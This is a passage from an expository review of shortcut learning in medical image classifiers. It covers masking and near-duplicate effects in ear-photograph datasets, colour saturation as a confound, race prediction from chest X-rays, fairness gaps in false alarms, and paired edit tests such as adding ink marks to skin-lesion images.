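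On Chile and Ohio, hiding the eardrum hardly changed the transformer's internal AUC. The other three networks behaved the same way, and all four scored at least 0.91 on both collections with the largest mask. On Türkiye, the transformer's internal AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.53, which is no better than guessing given the size of the test set. The paper's abstract reports a smaller fall for Türkiye, from 0.86 to 0.65, averaged over the four networks. The 0.65 is for a mask extent of 0.9, and the average at 1.0 was 0.53.

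The experiment indicates that the corners of the Turkish photographs contain almost no usable information about the diagnosis, so a network trained on the full photographs can't get much from them. This is a narrower claim than Xu and colleagues' conclusion that models trained on the Turkish images rely more on meaningful signs of disease, because the network could still be using a misleading clue inside the ellipse, such as the colour of the light.

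Earwax is probably not an innocent explanation for the high scores, although it sits in the ear canal and an ellipse over the eardrum could leave some of it visible. Earwax accounts for a third of the abnormal images from Chile, but also for 40% of those from Türkiye, where the masked networks failed, and for none of those from Ohio, where they succeeded.

### Near-duplicates in the Chilean collection

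The Chilean collection has 880 images of 180 patients, so many ears appear more than once. To find near-duplicates, Xu and colleagues compared the features that trained networks computed for each image and grouped the images whose features almost matched. They found 145 groups, the largest with 17 images. Of the 160 test images, 84 (52%) had a near-duplicate in the training set.

A network can classify such an image by recognising the particular ear. If the skin in the corner of a test image matches the skin in a training image labelled "abnormal", the network can repeat that label without having learned anything about ears in general. Unlike this, a shortcut such as lighting would also work for new patients at the same hospital, but both produce a high internal score and a poor external one.

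Recognition of near-duplicate images could explain most of the Chilean result. Suppose a network has memorised the correct labels for the 84 test images with near-duplicates and gives the other 76 the same intermediate score. Its AUC would be about 0.91, given the mix of normal and abnormal images in the two groups. The actual networks had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.97 with the largest mask.

All four networks did better on test images with near-duplicates than on those without, at every mask size. The size of the difference is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. For the DenseNet-161 network at an extent of 0.9, the AUC is 0.90 for images with near-duplicates, 0.60 for those without, and 0.94 overall. The overall AUC also includes pairs with one image from each group, but even if the network had ranked all of those pairs correctly, the overall figure could not have been higher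 than about 0.90.

Xu and colleagues recommend dividing such collections by patient, as Zech and colleagues did with their radiographs. Repeating the masking experiment with the Chilean images divided this way would show how much of the score depends on recognising ears.

### Two styles of photograph in Ohio

Near-duplicates can't explain the Ohio result, since only 6 of the 72 test images had one in the training set. But the photographs of normal and abnormal ears differ in style. When Xu and colleagues loosened the criterion for grouping images, two large groups appeared, one of 117 images, all of normal ears, and one of 90, mostly of ears with effusion. They attribute the two styles to differences in technique and settings. They also noticed that photographs of normal ears usually show the whole eardrum, while those of abnormal ears are often close-ups of one part.

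Ohio has 179 normal and 179 abnormal images. A rule that gave the 117 images in the first style a low score and all the others the same higher score would have an AUC of 0.83 without using any information about disease. The style would still be partly visible around the ellipse, because a wide view shows the ear canal in the corners and a close-up may not. The corners of a close-up could show some of the eardrum, so the mask may not have hidden every sign of disease.

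The grouping needs some caution because it used features from networks trained on these collections, presumably to separate normal ears from abnormal ones. Such networks tend to give similar features to images with the same diagnosis, so a group of only normal ears is less surprising than it looks. People can see the difference in framing in the photographs without relying on the grouping.

Some of the clues outside the eardrum may not be specific to one hospital. With the largest mask, the two convolutional networks trained on Chile had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.76 on Ohio, well above guessing, and they can't have done this by recognising patients. The same designs trained on Ohio scored only 0.46 and 0.33 on Chile. Colour may be one shared clue, since in both collections the colours in abnormal images vary more in how vivid they are than those in normal images.

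## Colour saturation: measuring it and changing it

Researchers have to measure the colour saturation of ear photographs to find out how well it predicts the diagnosis, and they have to change the colours to find out whether a trained network uses saturation.

### Hue, saturation and value

A digital photograph stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255. Hue, saturation and value describe the same colour in another way. Hue is the position on a colour wheel, with red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Value is the largest of the three amounts. Saturation is the gap between the largest and smallest amounts, as a share of the largest:

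S = (max − min) / max

It runs from 0 for grey to 1 for a pure colour.

A pinkish-brown pixel with red, green and blue amounts of (200, 120, 100) has a value of 200, a hue of 12° and a saturation of (200 − 100)/200 = 0.5. Moving the green and blue amounts halfway towards 200 halves the saturation without changing the hue or value. This gives (200, 160, 150), which has a saturation of 50/200 = 0.25.

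The formula can give misleading values in dark areas. A nearly black pixel such as (10, 5, 4) has a saturation of 0.6, although it does not look vivid. Pure black has a saturation of 0 by convention, and a white reflection is also close to 0. Shadows, glare and black borders therefore affect an image's saturation figures even when the tissue has the same colour.

Value also differs from perceived brightness. A common formula for converting colour to grey adds 30% of the red, 59% of the green and 11% of the blue. By that measure, halving the saturation of the example pixel raises its brightness from 142 to 171, so a classifier that reacts to the edit may be reacting to the lighter skin. Some software avoids the change in brightness by mixing each pixel with its own grey, so "reducing saturation by 50%" can mean two different edits. Mixing at half strength gives (171, 131, 121), which has the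 original brightness but a saturation of 0.29.

### Predicting ear disease from one number

Xu and colleagues calculated six numbers for each ear photograph, the average and the spread (standard deviation) of hue, saturation and value. They then trained two logistic regressions on each collection to separate normal from abnormal ears. One used all six numbers, and the other used only the spread of saturation. The AUCs were:

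| Trained on | Numbers used | Internal test | Chile | Ohio | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | All six | 0.91 | – | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Ohio | All six | 0.92 | 0.66 | – | 0.67 |
| Türkiye | All six | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.81 | – |
| Chile | Saturation spread | 0.89 | – | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Ohio | Saturation spread | 0.86 | 0.85 | – | 0.66 |
| Türkiye | Saturation spread | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.87 | – |

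Using only the spread of saturation, the Chilean model scored 0.89 on held-out Chilean images and 0.87 on the Ohio images. It could not have recognised individual ears from this measure, so the near-duplicates that may explain the Chilean masking results don't explain its score on the Chilean images. The near-duplicates do make that score less certain, because many of the images show the same ears.

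The result shows that the Chile and Ohio collections contain a simple colour clue. The researchers edited no images and tested no image classifier, so they did not establish whether the four networks in the masking experiment used that clue. Those networks trained on images with randomly altered colours, which should have made them less likely to rely on overall saturation, but they could still have used colour differences between parts of the same image.

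### Why the external results repeat

In the bottom three rows, the external scores for each collection are identical whichever collection the model came from: 0.85 on Chile, 0.87 on Ohio and 0.66 on Türkiye. This follows from how the AUC works. With x for the spread of saturation, a logistic regression on that one number calculates the probability of an abnormal ear as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

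Training sets a and b. If b is positive, p always rises with x, so the model ranks the images in order of x. The AUC depends only on this ranking, so every model with a positive b has the same AUC on the same images.

All three models had a positive b. One extra unit of spread multiplied the odds of an abnormal label by 1.22 in the Chilean model, 1.25 in the Ohio model and 1.09 in the Turkish model. These differences in the size of b affect the probabilities and any decision threshold, but not the ranking. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so the only thing learned in training that affected it was the sign of b. If the Turkish model had learned a negative b, its AUCs would have been 0.15 on Chile and 0.13 on Ohio.

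The high external scores therefore show that saturation spread is associated with the label in the same way in the Chile and Ohio collections. They are not evidence that a model learned anything especially useful about one collection from the other, because sorting the Ohio images by saturation spread, without any training, would give the same 0.87.

Xu and colleagues are wrong to interpret the Turkish model's low internal score and high external scores as a sign of reduced reliance on artefacts, because the model has no other information to rely on. Its internal score of 0.52 comes from the 172 Turkish test images, while the other two models' score of 0.66 appears to come from the whole Turkish collection. The association seems weaker in the test images than in the rest.

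Their broader warning that external validation can't be a gold standard when collections share a bias holds up well. A developer who trained a model on the images from Chile and tested it on those from Ohio could have reported an external AUC of 0.87, even though the model used only one colour statistic from each image.

The argument doesn't apply to the six-number models, whose rankings depend on the weight each number gets. The Chilean model scored only 0.76 on the Ohio data, worse than saturation spread alone. It had learned that darker photographs were more likely to be abnormal, with the odds falling by 9% for each extra unit of average value. In Ohio, average value made almost no difference, so the extra numbers probably lowered the model's score there.

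### Could vivid colour be a sign of disease?

Doctors do use eardrum colour in diagnosis. According to *New Approaches and Technologies to Improve Accuracy of Acute Otitis Media Diagnosis*, official guidelines count intense redness or a yellow colour as a sign of inflammation in acute otitis media, a sudden infection of the middle ear. *Population-based otoscopic and audiometric assessment of a birth cohort* lists a white, yellow, amber or blue eardrum among the signs of effusion, the only disease in the Ohio collection. However, *Acute Otitis Media* describes a study of 85 infants and children in which eardrum colour alone was not useful for diagnosis, and crying or a fever can redden a healthy ear.

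Acute inflammation is unlikely to explain the scores in the table. The Chilean and Ohio collections have no images labelled acute otitis media, and the Turkish collection, which has 119, shows the weakest association. In addition, the predictive measure was the *spread* of saturation, which can be high in an image whose colours are dull on average.

A patch of a different colour is a better candidate explanation. The abnormal images from Chile are split equally between chronic infection, earwax and myringosclerosis (chalky white deposits in the eardrum). White deposits on a pink eardrum would raise the spread of saturation, as might amber fluid behind part of it. Such patches would be a real but crude sign of disease. But earwax is also common in the Turkish images and should have a similar effect there, so this explanation is incomplete too.

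Xu and colleagues suspect the lighting and camera settings, which could produce the same pattern, as could glare or shadow in the ear canal. Calculating the spread separately for the eardrum and its surroundings could help narrow down the cause. If the surroundings alone gave an AUC near 0.85, colour changes in the eardrum could not be the main reason. Earwax would need to be considered separately because it lies in the canal.

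Retraining networks on images without colour can help test how much colour matters, but may not settle the question. In *Color Dependence Analysis in a CNN-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis System*, Viscaino, Talamilla and colleagues (2022) trained networks on ear images in greyscale and on the red, green and blue amounts separately. The networks classified each image as a normal ear, chronic infection, effusion or earwax. The best network used only the green amounts, shown as a grey image, and had a reported accuracy of 92.6%. That figure is an average of four yes-or-no accuracies, which makes it higher than the share of images the network put in the right class, about 85%. The equivalent share was about 83% for ordinary greyscale and would be 25% for guessing.

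These results show that networks can perform well without hue or saturation, but not that they can perform well without evidence of inflammation. Redness still appears in the green image as a difference in brightness, because haemoglobin, the red substance in blood, absorbs green light and makes blood vessels look dark. The researchers also divided the images at random, although 22,000 of them came from only 195 patients, and did not train a full-colour network for comparison.

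### Changing the saturation in test images

Learning whether a particular network uses saturation takes a fixed-model test. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) recommends changing a property in small steps and measuring how steeply the output responds, which shows more than a single before-and-after comparison. For ear photographs, the test could go as follows:

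1. Multiply the saturation of every pixel by 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. The factor of 1 checks that converting the image to hue, saturation and value and back has no effect by itself.
2. Record how far each edit moves the network's score. Use the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a probability that is already near 0 or 1 can hardly move. Plot the average change for normal and abnormal ears separately.
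3. Repeat the edits on the eardrum alone and on the surroundings alone, with a gradual transition at the border.
4. To change the spread without changing the average, replace each saturation S with m + k(S − m), where m is the image's average saturation and k is less than 1.
5. Give every image the same average and spread of saturation, and measure the AUC again.

The last step is necessary because the earlier edits can leave the AUC unchanged even if the network depends on saturation. If raising the saturation increases every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, although more healthy ears may cross the decision threshold. Making the images equally saturated removes the difference in saturation between normal and abnormal ears. A large drop in AUC would then suggest that the network had been using that difference, provided the edited images still look like ordinary photographs.

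The separate edits to the eardrum and surroundings help to show what the network compares. Suppose one network responds to the saturation of the eardrum, another to that of the surroundings, and a third to the ratio between the two:

| Edit | Uses the eardrum | Uses the surroundings | Uses the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Score changes | Score changes | No change |
| Eardrum only | Score changes | No change | Score changes |
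| Surroundings only | No change | Score changes | Score changes |

A researcher who edited only the surroundings could not tell the last two networks apart. The difference matters because comparing the eardrum with the skin around it may be a sensible way to judge its colour under an unknown lamp, while using the skin to identify the lamp is a shortcut.

A plot of score changes also needs a baseline, because photographs of the same patient differ even without editing. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) tested a melanoma classifier on skin photographs that had not been selected for quality. Changes in brightness, contrast and orientation moved the scores of 16 of 101 lesions across the decision threshold. But among 79 lesions with more than one photograph, 24 had unedited photographs with scores on both sides of the threshold. If a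 colour edit changes scores less than a second photograph would, its effect is a minor problem by comparison.

### Colour edits in melanoma classifiers

Vannucci, Coppolecchia and Siciliano (2026), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Robust XAI*, edited the colours of 935 test images for a fixed melanoma classifier. They trained a DenseNet-121 network on HAM10000 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, then changed five properties at once in 1,792 combinations per image. For each property, they calculated how much of the variation in the predictions it caused:

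first-order index = variance of the average prediction at each setting / variance of all predictions

The averages cover all settings of the other four properties. A total index also includes effects that a property has only in combination with others.

| Property | Range of change | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | ±36° | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Brightness | ±50% | 0.24 | 0.38 |
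| Saturation | ±50% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Contrast | ±20% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Sharpness | ±20% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

On average, 14.2% of the edited versions received a different diagnosis from the original image. The figure was 19.9% for melanomas and 12.7% for other lesions.

The ranking depends on how widely each property was varied, because a wider range can change the predictions more. For skin, ±36° is a wide range of hue. It turns the example pixel (200, 120, 100) into a yellow (200, 180, 100) at one end and a strong pink (200, 100, 140) at the other. Training also included random changes in contrast, but not in hue or saturation, which may partly explain why contrast mattered less.

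Vannucci and colleagues conclude that the model is an expert on shapes but is confused by colour. Their experiment doesn't support the claim about shapes, since it changed no shapes and the classifier's AUC was only 0.72. It also doesn't show that the network used a shortcut, because dermatologists consider a lesion's colour too, and the edits changed the lesion and the surrounding skin together.

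Recolouring only the lesion has a different problem, which is that a model may be right to respond strongly to the lesion's colour. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) presents a tool that lets a user outline part of an image, change its colour, shape or position, and see how the prediction changes. In one example, recolouring a mole changed the prediction from mole, at 54.79%, to benign keratosis-like lesion, at 99.80%. That is a large effect, but it comes from a single image whose original prediction was uncertain, and the network's accuracy was only 64.6%. Hryniewska and colleagues say that a specialist must decide whether a given change ought to matter.

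In another test, they changed the patient's skin colour, moved the lesion and rotated it by 180° in the same image. The prediction changed considerably, and they suggest that the model could be biased. Because they made all three changes together, the result doesn't show whether skin colour affected the prediction.

Generated images allow a cleaner comparison. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used an image generator that accepts a target average colour, and changed only that input. The melanoma classifiers' logits moved by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, enough to raise a probability of 50% to between 70% and 92%, and darker images scored higher. Colour therefore affects the classifiers, but the target covers the whole picture, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of dark lesions from that of dim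 lighting.

### Skin colour, contrast and lighting

Photographs of darker and lighter skin often differ in more than skin colour. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) examined the contrast between lesion and skin in 642 photographs of varied skin tones. People picked three points on each lesion and three on the skin nearby, and a formula turned the average colours into a contrast score. Networks trained on ISIC images did better on the high-contrast half. The performance gap between light and dark skin was clear among low-contrast images but almost absent among high-contrast ones.

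This suggests that low contrast accounts for part of what looks like a skin-tone effect. But the researchers did not edit any images, so the low-contrast lesions may have been harder to diagnose for other reasons. Editing the surrounding skin changes both skin colour and contrast, so either could cause a network's response.

In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) left the lesion unchanged and repainted the surrounding skin in tones for the six levels of the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from very light skin that always burns to deeply pigmented skin. In one test, they placed each of 150 lesions on all six backgrounds to see whether the diagnosis changed. They also trained on repainted images, and report that this cut background-driven errors to nearly a quarter without lowering accuracy. Since random backgrounds worked too, they conclude that breaking the link between background and label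 matters more than the particular skin tones.

Their method finds the lesion from the classifier's own heatmaps, which is a weakness if the images serve as a test. The masks had an average overlap of 0.422 with dermatologists' outlines, calculated as the shared area divided by the total area that either covers. At this score, a mask the same size as the lesion contains only about 59% of it. Repainting everything outside the mask would cover the rest of the lesion, and a changed diagnosis could then be due to the missing part.

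Measuring the original skin tone is difficult as well. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) found that estimates from small patches of skin shifted by a consistent amount with each lighting set-up. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) found that the lesion's pigment and its contrast with the skin can dominate measures of skin tone. Differences between images grouped by measured tone may therefore partly reflect lighting or the lesion.

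Yang, Rezk and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these influences in *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images*. One network compresses the colour of a photograph into a short code, and another rebuilds the photograph from that code and a colourless version. Swapping in a code from another photograph changes the colours but keeps the structure. To make the colourless version, Yang and colleagues convert each image to grey with a formula that changes at random during training. An ordinary greyscale image would still show how dark the skin is, which would leave the code with little control over darkness.

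To find out what the code represents, Yang and colleagues took series of photographs while changing one thing at a time: blood flow in the skin, the camera's white balance or the colour of the lamp. Each series traced a path through the possible codes, and moving another image's code in the same direction imitated that change. The ear and skin experiments lack an edit that changes the lighting without changing the skin, and this method could provide one. So far Yang and colleagues have used their images to train lesion classifiers, not to test whether an existing classifier relies on lighting.

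### Colours that no patient could have

The method by Yang and colleagues also shows how a colour edit can go wrong in detail. Without a correction, scars and ink marks lost their own colour when the rest of the skin changed. The correction limits the edit at each pixel:

new colour = old colour + (1 − w) × (proposed colour − old colour)

The weight w is high where the network failed to reproduce the original colour, as it does for ink, so the ink stays unchanged. This suits a change of skin tone, but a change of lamp would also alter how the ink looks.

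Repainted backgrounds have a similar flaw. Attia and Mukherjee note that redness often looks purple, brown or grey on dark skin. Surrounding a bright red lesion from a light-skinned patient with dark skin may therefore create a combination that clinicians would never see. If the network then changes its diagnosis, the cause may be the skin tone, the contrast or the mismatch between lesion and skin. Repainting the background in nearly the original tone helps to rule out the repainting itself as the cause, but not the mismatch.

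Raising saturation creates impossible images sooner than lowering it does. A pixel with a saturation of 0.8 reaches the maximum of 1 at a factor of 1.25. At a factor of 1.5, every pixel that started above 0.67 ends at 1, so differences between vivid reds disappear and the inflamed parts of an eardrum may merge into one flat patch. Brightening an image can also lower its saturation, because no colour value can exceed 255. Multiplying (200, 120, 100) by 1.5 gives (300, 180, 150), which the file has to store as (255, 180, 150), and the saturation falls from 0.5 to 0.41.

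A practical limit for edits to saturation is the range of colours in unedited photographs from several clinics. Clinicians can also check a sample of edited images and reject any that do not look real to them, but they all need to see the same colours. *Automated Diagnosis of Otitis Media* describes a study in which seven experts judged eardrum photographs on colour-calibrated laptops. The researchers posted a laptop to each expert because ordinary screens show colours differently.

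## Changing brightness, contrast and fine detail in radiographs

Researchers can alter the brightness, contrast and fine detail of a radiograph, though it has no hue or saturation. The best-known such experiments tried to find out how neural networks recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally can't do.

### Clipping, windowing and filtering

Clipping sets a limit on brightness and replaces every pixel above it with the limit itself. Windowing selects a range of values, stretches it to fill the scale from black to white, and clips everything outside it. Radiology software does this so that doctors can see small differences between similar tissues. Here are four pixels on a scale from 0 to 255:

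| Version | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 120 | 160 | 230 |
| Clipped at 60% of the maximum (153) | 40 | 120 | 153 | 153 |
| Windowed from 100 to 200 | 0 | 51 | 153 | 255 |

Clipping erases the difference between the two brightest pixels and does not change the darker ones. The window widens the gap between the middle pixels from 40 to 102, but erases all differences among values below 100 and among values above 200. A narrower window gives more contrast, and moving the window to higher values darkens the image.

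Filtering separates broad shapes from fine detail. In a row of pixels with the values 100, 104, 180 and 184, averaging each pair gives 102, 102, 182 and 182, which keeps the large step but loses the small ripple. Subtracting those averages from the original values leaves −2, 2, −2 and 2, which is just the ripple. A low-pass filter keeps the broad shapes, and a high-pass filter keeps the fine detail. In practice, researchers use a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves of different widths, then delete some of the waves and rebuild the image from the rest. A band-pass filter keeps only the waves within a certain range of widths, while a notch filter deletes only those waves.

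### Searching for the source of race predictions

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Their ResNet34 networks, each trained on one of three American chest X-ray collections, had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on held-out images from the same collection and 0.91 to 0.98 on images from the other collections.

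Simple models that used facts about the patients instead of images did much worse. The AUC was 0.55 for body mass index, at most 0.61 for the disease labels, and 0.65 for age, sex, disease and build together.

The researchers then edited images from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. Many of the detailed results are in the team's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021). Each range below covers the racial groups, bands of detail or positions tested. The middle column shows whether each test used a retrained or a fixed model.

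| Edit | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| None (DenseNet-121) | – | 0.93–0.94 |
| Bright pixels clipped at 60% | Retrained | 0.96 (Black patients) |
| Only one of six bands of detail kept | Retrained | 0.75–0.87 (White patients) |
| All six bands deleted | Retrained | 0.82 (White patients) |
| Image shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | Retrained | 0.78–0.79 |
| Image shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels | Retrained | 0.63–0.66 |
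| One ninth of the image blacked out | Retrained | 0.90–0.91 (White patients) |
| Only one ninth of the image kept | Retrained | 0.60–0.88 (White patients) |
| Lungs hidden | Fixed | 0.85–0.87 |
| Only the lungs visible | Fixed | 0.68–0.74 |
| Noise added | Fixed | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred | Fixed | 0.64–0.72 |

The figures for noise and blur come from the published article. A table in the preprint gives lower ones, 0.64–0.72 for noise and 0.59–0.64 for blur.

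Bone is bright on a radiograph, and its average density differs between racial groups, so Gichoya and colleagues clipped the brightest pixels to try to remove information about bone density. The AUC for Black patients didn't fall, so the network did not need differences among those pixels. However, bone dimmer than the limit stayed in the picture, and the researchers concede that they could not check how much remained.

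They also write that one ninth of the image was usually enough to match the whole image almost exactly. That is roughly true of the top row of the grid, where the AUC was 0.87 or 0.88, but it was 0.81 or 0.82 in the middle row and between 0.60 and 0.75 in the bottom row.

### Why no single edit located the signal

The frequency bands carried largely redundant information, so removing any one of them had little effect. Five of the six bands each gave an AUC between 0.84 and 0.87 on their own. With all six deleted, the model still reached an AUC of 0.82 using only the coarsest and finest detail. High-pass filtered images still held enough information for classification when radiologists on the team could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

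Some of these experiments retrained networks on the edited images, while others tested an already trained network on them. Networks trained on low-pass filtered images did well until the images were visibly blurred, but a network trained on ordinary images did poorly on blurred ones, perhaps because they were unfamiliar. The lung results also come from networks that were not retrained, so they are weak evidence that most of the signal lies outside the lungs.

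Another difficulty is that some possible causes affect the whole image. A change in exposure alters every pixel, so its effect remains in the rest of the image after a region or a band of detail is cut out. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite work in which Burns and colleagues identified race from the number of pixels at each grey level, without using the pixels' positions.

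Gichoya and colleagues doubted that local imaging habits were responsible, because the networks also worked at other hospitals and on images from a single machine or location. This rules out a quirk of one hospital or machine, but not a habit that many hospitals share, such as X-raying very ill patients in bed.

Differences in disease may also contribute more than the AUC of 0.61 from the labels suggests. The article reports an AUC of only 0.75 for a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases. But balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so part of that drop could come from less training data.

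### Exposure, field of view and missed diagnoses

In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter edited radiographs to imitate differences in exposure and field of view, which depend on how staff take and process the image. The edits influenced AI predictions of race. Sutariya and Petersen cite the study as finding that the view, the direction of the beam through the patient, contributes heavily to race recognition.

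Lotter also looked at underdiagnosis, which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues define as falsely reporting that a patient is healthy. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), they had found that it was more common in some groups, including Black patients. According to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), Lotter reduced a gap between racial groups by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view.

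Those thresholds depend on the view, not on the patient's race. If a model scores bedside images differently, and one group has more of them, that group will have a different error rate even if the model doesn't infer race. Lotter's result is good evidence that the way hospitals take X-rays contributes to the gap, but it doesn't show that the diagnostic model used race.

*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also attributes race recognition to differences in how radiographs are taken rather than to anatomy. The system compares two sets of images and describes the differences in words. On a benchmark of 57 pairs of image sets with known differences, its top answer was right for only 47% of pairs, so its descriptions are better treated as suggestions to test.

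### From a detectable trait to a harmful one

Three claims are easy to run together here, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Race can be predicted from the image | Train a network to predict race from ordinary or edited images |
| A diagnostic model uses race | Change the features linked to race and measure the change in the *disease* score |
| This use harms patients | Compare missed diagnoses and false alarms between groups, with and without the change |

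Gichoya and colleagues tested their edited images on networks that predict race, so all the edits bear on the claim that race can be predicted. They acknowledge that they established no new disparities, but they also write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes, a claim their experiments did not test.

The preprint came closer to testing whether a disease model uses information about race. The team trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its features, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.77 for race, 0.93 for sex and 0.82 for age in a similar test on CheXpert.

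But a model's features can contain information that its diagnoses don't depend on. Sutariya and Petersen describe studies by Glocker and colleagues in which race was about as easy to read from a disease model as from a network trained only on everyday photographs, which can't have learned to use race to diagnose chest disease. Differences between racial groups were more pronounced in the features of a chest X-ray foundation model (a network trained for reuse in many tasks) that Glocker, Jones and colleagues examined in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023).

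Sutariya and Petersen tested whether edits to radiographs make race harder to read from a disease model. One edit, called CLAHE, divides the image into small tiles and spreads out the grey levels in each, which increases local contrast. The others cropped the image to a box around the lungs or masked everything outside them. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR with each edit and obtained these AUCs:

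| Edit | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Disease, MIMIC-CXR | Disease, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Outside of the lungs masked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |

Changing the contrast made almost no difference. Even before this change, race was harder to detect than in the preprint's disease model, perhaps because Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal views and one image per patient.

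They conclude that cropping can reduce racial shortcut learning. That goes beyond the evidence, because they measured how easily race could be read from the images, not whether the diagnosis depended on it. Cropping also reduced the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups only on CheXpert, from 0.078 to 0.068. The difference rose slightly on MIMIC-CXR.

### Testing whether a diagnosis uses the trait

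One way to test whether a disease classifier uses demographic information is to edit a network's features instead of its images. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap*, did this for age and sex, but not race. Sharma used a foundation model to turn each radiograph into a list of numbers (its features), calculated how the average list differed between older and younger patients and between men and women, removed those differences, and retrained a simple disease classifier. The AUC for detecting an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs fell by 0.013 to 0.026.

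Such a drop has two possible causes. The classifier may have used age because ill patients in the dataset were older, or ageing and disease may change the image in similar ways, so that removing one also removes part of the other. Sharma therefore paired each ill patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that neither trait predicted the diagnosis, and repeated the test. Removing age or sex then lowered performance by at most 0.005 more than removing randomly reassigned ages and sexes did, and 0.005 was the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. This suggests that the original classifiers had used age and sex because the two traits predicted the diagnosis.

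In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) instead rank image regions by how much they matter to each of three models: a disease model, a second disease model trained on data balanced by sex, and a network that predicts sex. The first model may be using sex if its ranking is more like the sex predictor's than the second model's ranking is. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

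### Does it harm patients?

MIT News (2024) describes a study in which the models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the biggest "fairness gaps", or differences in performance between patient groups. This fits the idea that models use demographic shortcuts, but both results could also occur if the models respond strongly to how hospitals take X-rays.

Lotfinia and colleagues examined the errors of 117 chest X-ray models, each a simple classifier using features from one of nine existing networks. No model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC within either of the two hospitals, one in Boston and one at Stanford. At a shared threshold, however, false alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In Boston, the median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100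 radiographs without the finding. At Stanford, it was 6.

This can happen when a model gives one group higher scores overall. Suppose two ill patients in one group score 0.7 and 0.6, and two healthy patients score 0.4 and 0.3. In another group, every score is 0.2 higher. The AUC is 1.0 in both groups, but a threshold of 0.55 produces no false alarms in the first group and one in the second. A model can therefore rank patients equally well in both groups and still lead to unnecessary tests for more healthy people in one of them.

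The models may have ranked some groups less accurately than others, even though the AUC differences were not significant. In Boston, a typical test could detect only AUC differences of about 0.08 or more. Sensitivity, the share of ill patients detected, did not differ significantly by race at either hospital, so these results are evidence of unequal false alarms rather than unequal missed diagnoses.

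The direction of the beam, which is Lotter's explanation, can't fully account for the false alarm gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients at the same hospital with the same view, the gap was still significant in 102 of the 117 models, and in 88 when age was also held fixed. The gap also doesn't require a network that has learned to recognise race, because a similar pattern appeared when the features came from an untrained network with random parameters.

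Lotfinia and colleagues did not identify the cause of the gap in false alarms between racial groups. Exposure could still contribute, since it can vary between radiographs taken from the same direction. To test this, researchers could adjust the images so that brightness and contrast are similar across the groups, run them through the same models with the same thresholds, and see whether the gap narrows.

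## Adding or removing one object: ink marks, coloured patches and chest drains

A chest drain or an ink mark beside a mole affects only a small part of the image, unlike a change in exposure. Researchers can add or remove such an object, leave the rest of the image alone and run both versions through the same trained classifier. The patient's age, sex and disease are the same in both versions, so they can't explain a difference between the scores.

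### The paired difference

Write f(x) for the classifier's score on an original image and f(x′) for its score on the edited copy. There are two ways to average the change over n images:

mean difference = (1/n) Σ [f(x′) − f(x)]

mean absolute difference = (1/n) Σ |f(x′) − f(x)|

Suppose a classifier gives four lesions melanoma scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. After someone adds an ink mark to each image, the scores are 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The changes are +0.1, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.1. Their mean is 0, which suggests the ink made no difference, but the mean absolute difference is 0.15. Random changes don't cancel out in the mean absolute difference, so a clumsy edit can raise it even if the classifier ignores the object.

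Neither average shows how many diagnoses changed. With a threshold of 0.5, the second lesion's diagnosis changes to melanoma and the third's changes to harmless. Researchers need to count these two kinds of change separately, because the first leads to needless operations and the second to missed cancers.

### Ink around moles

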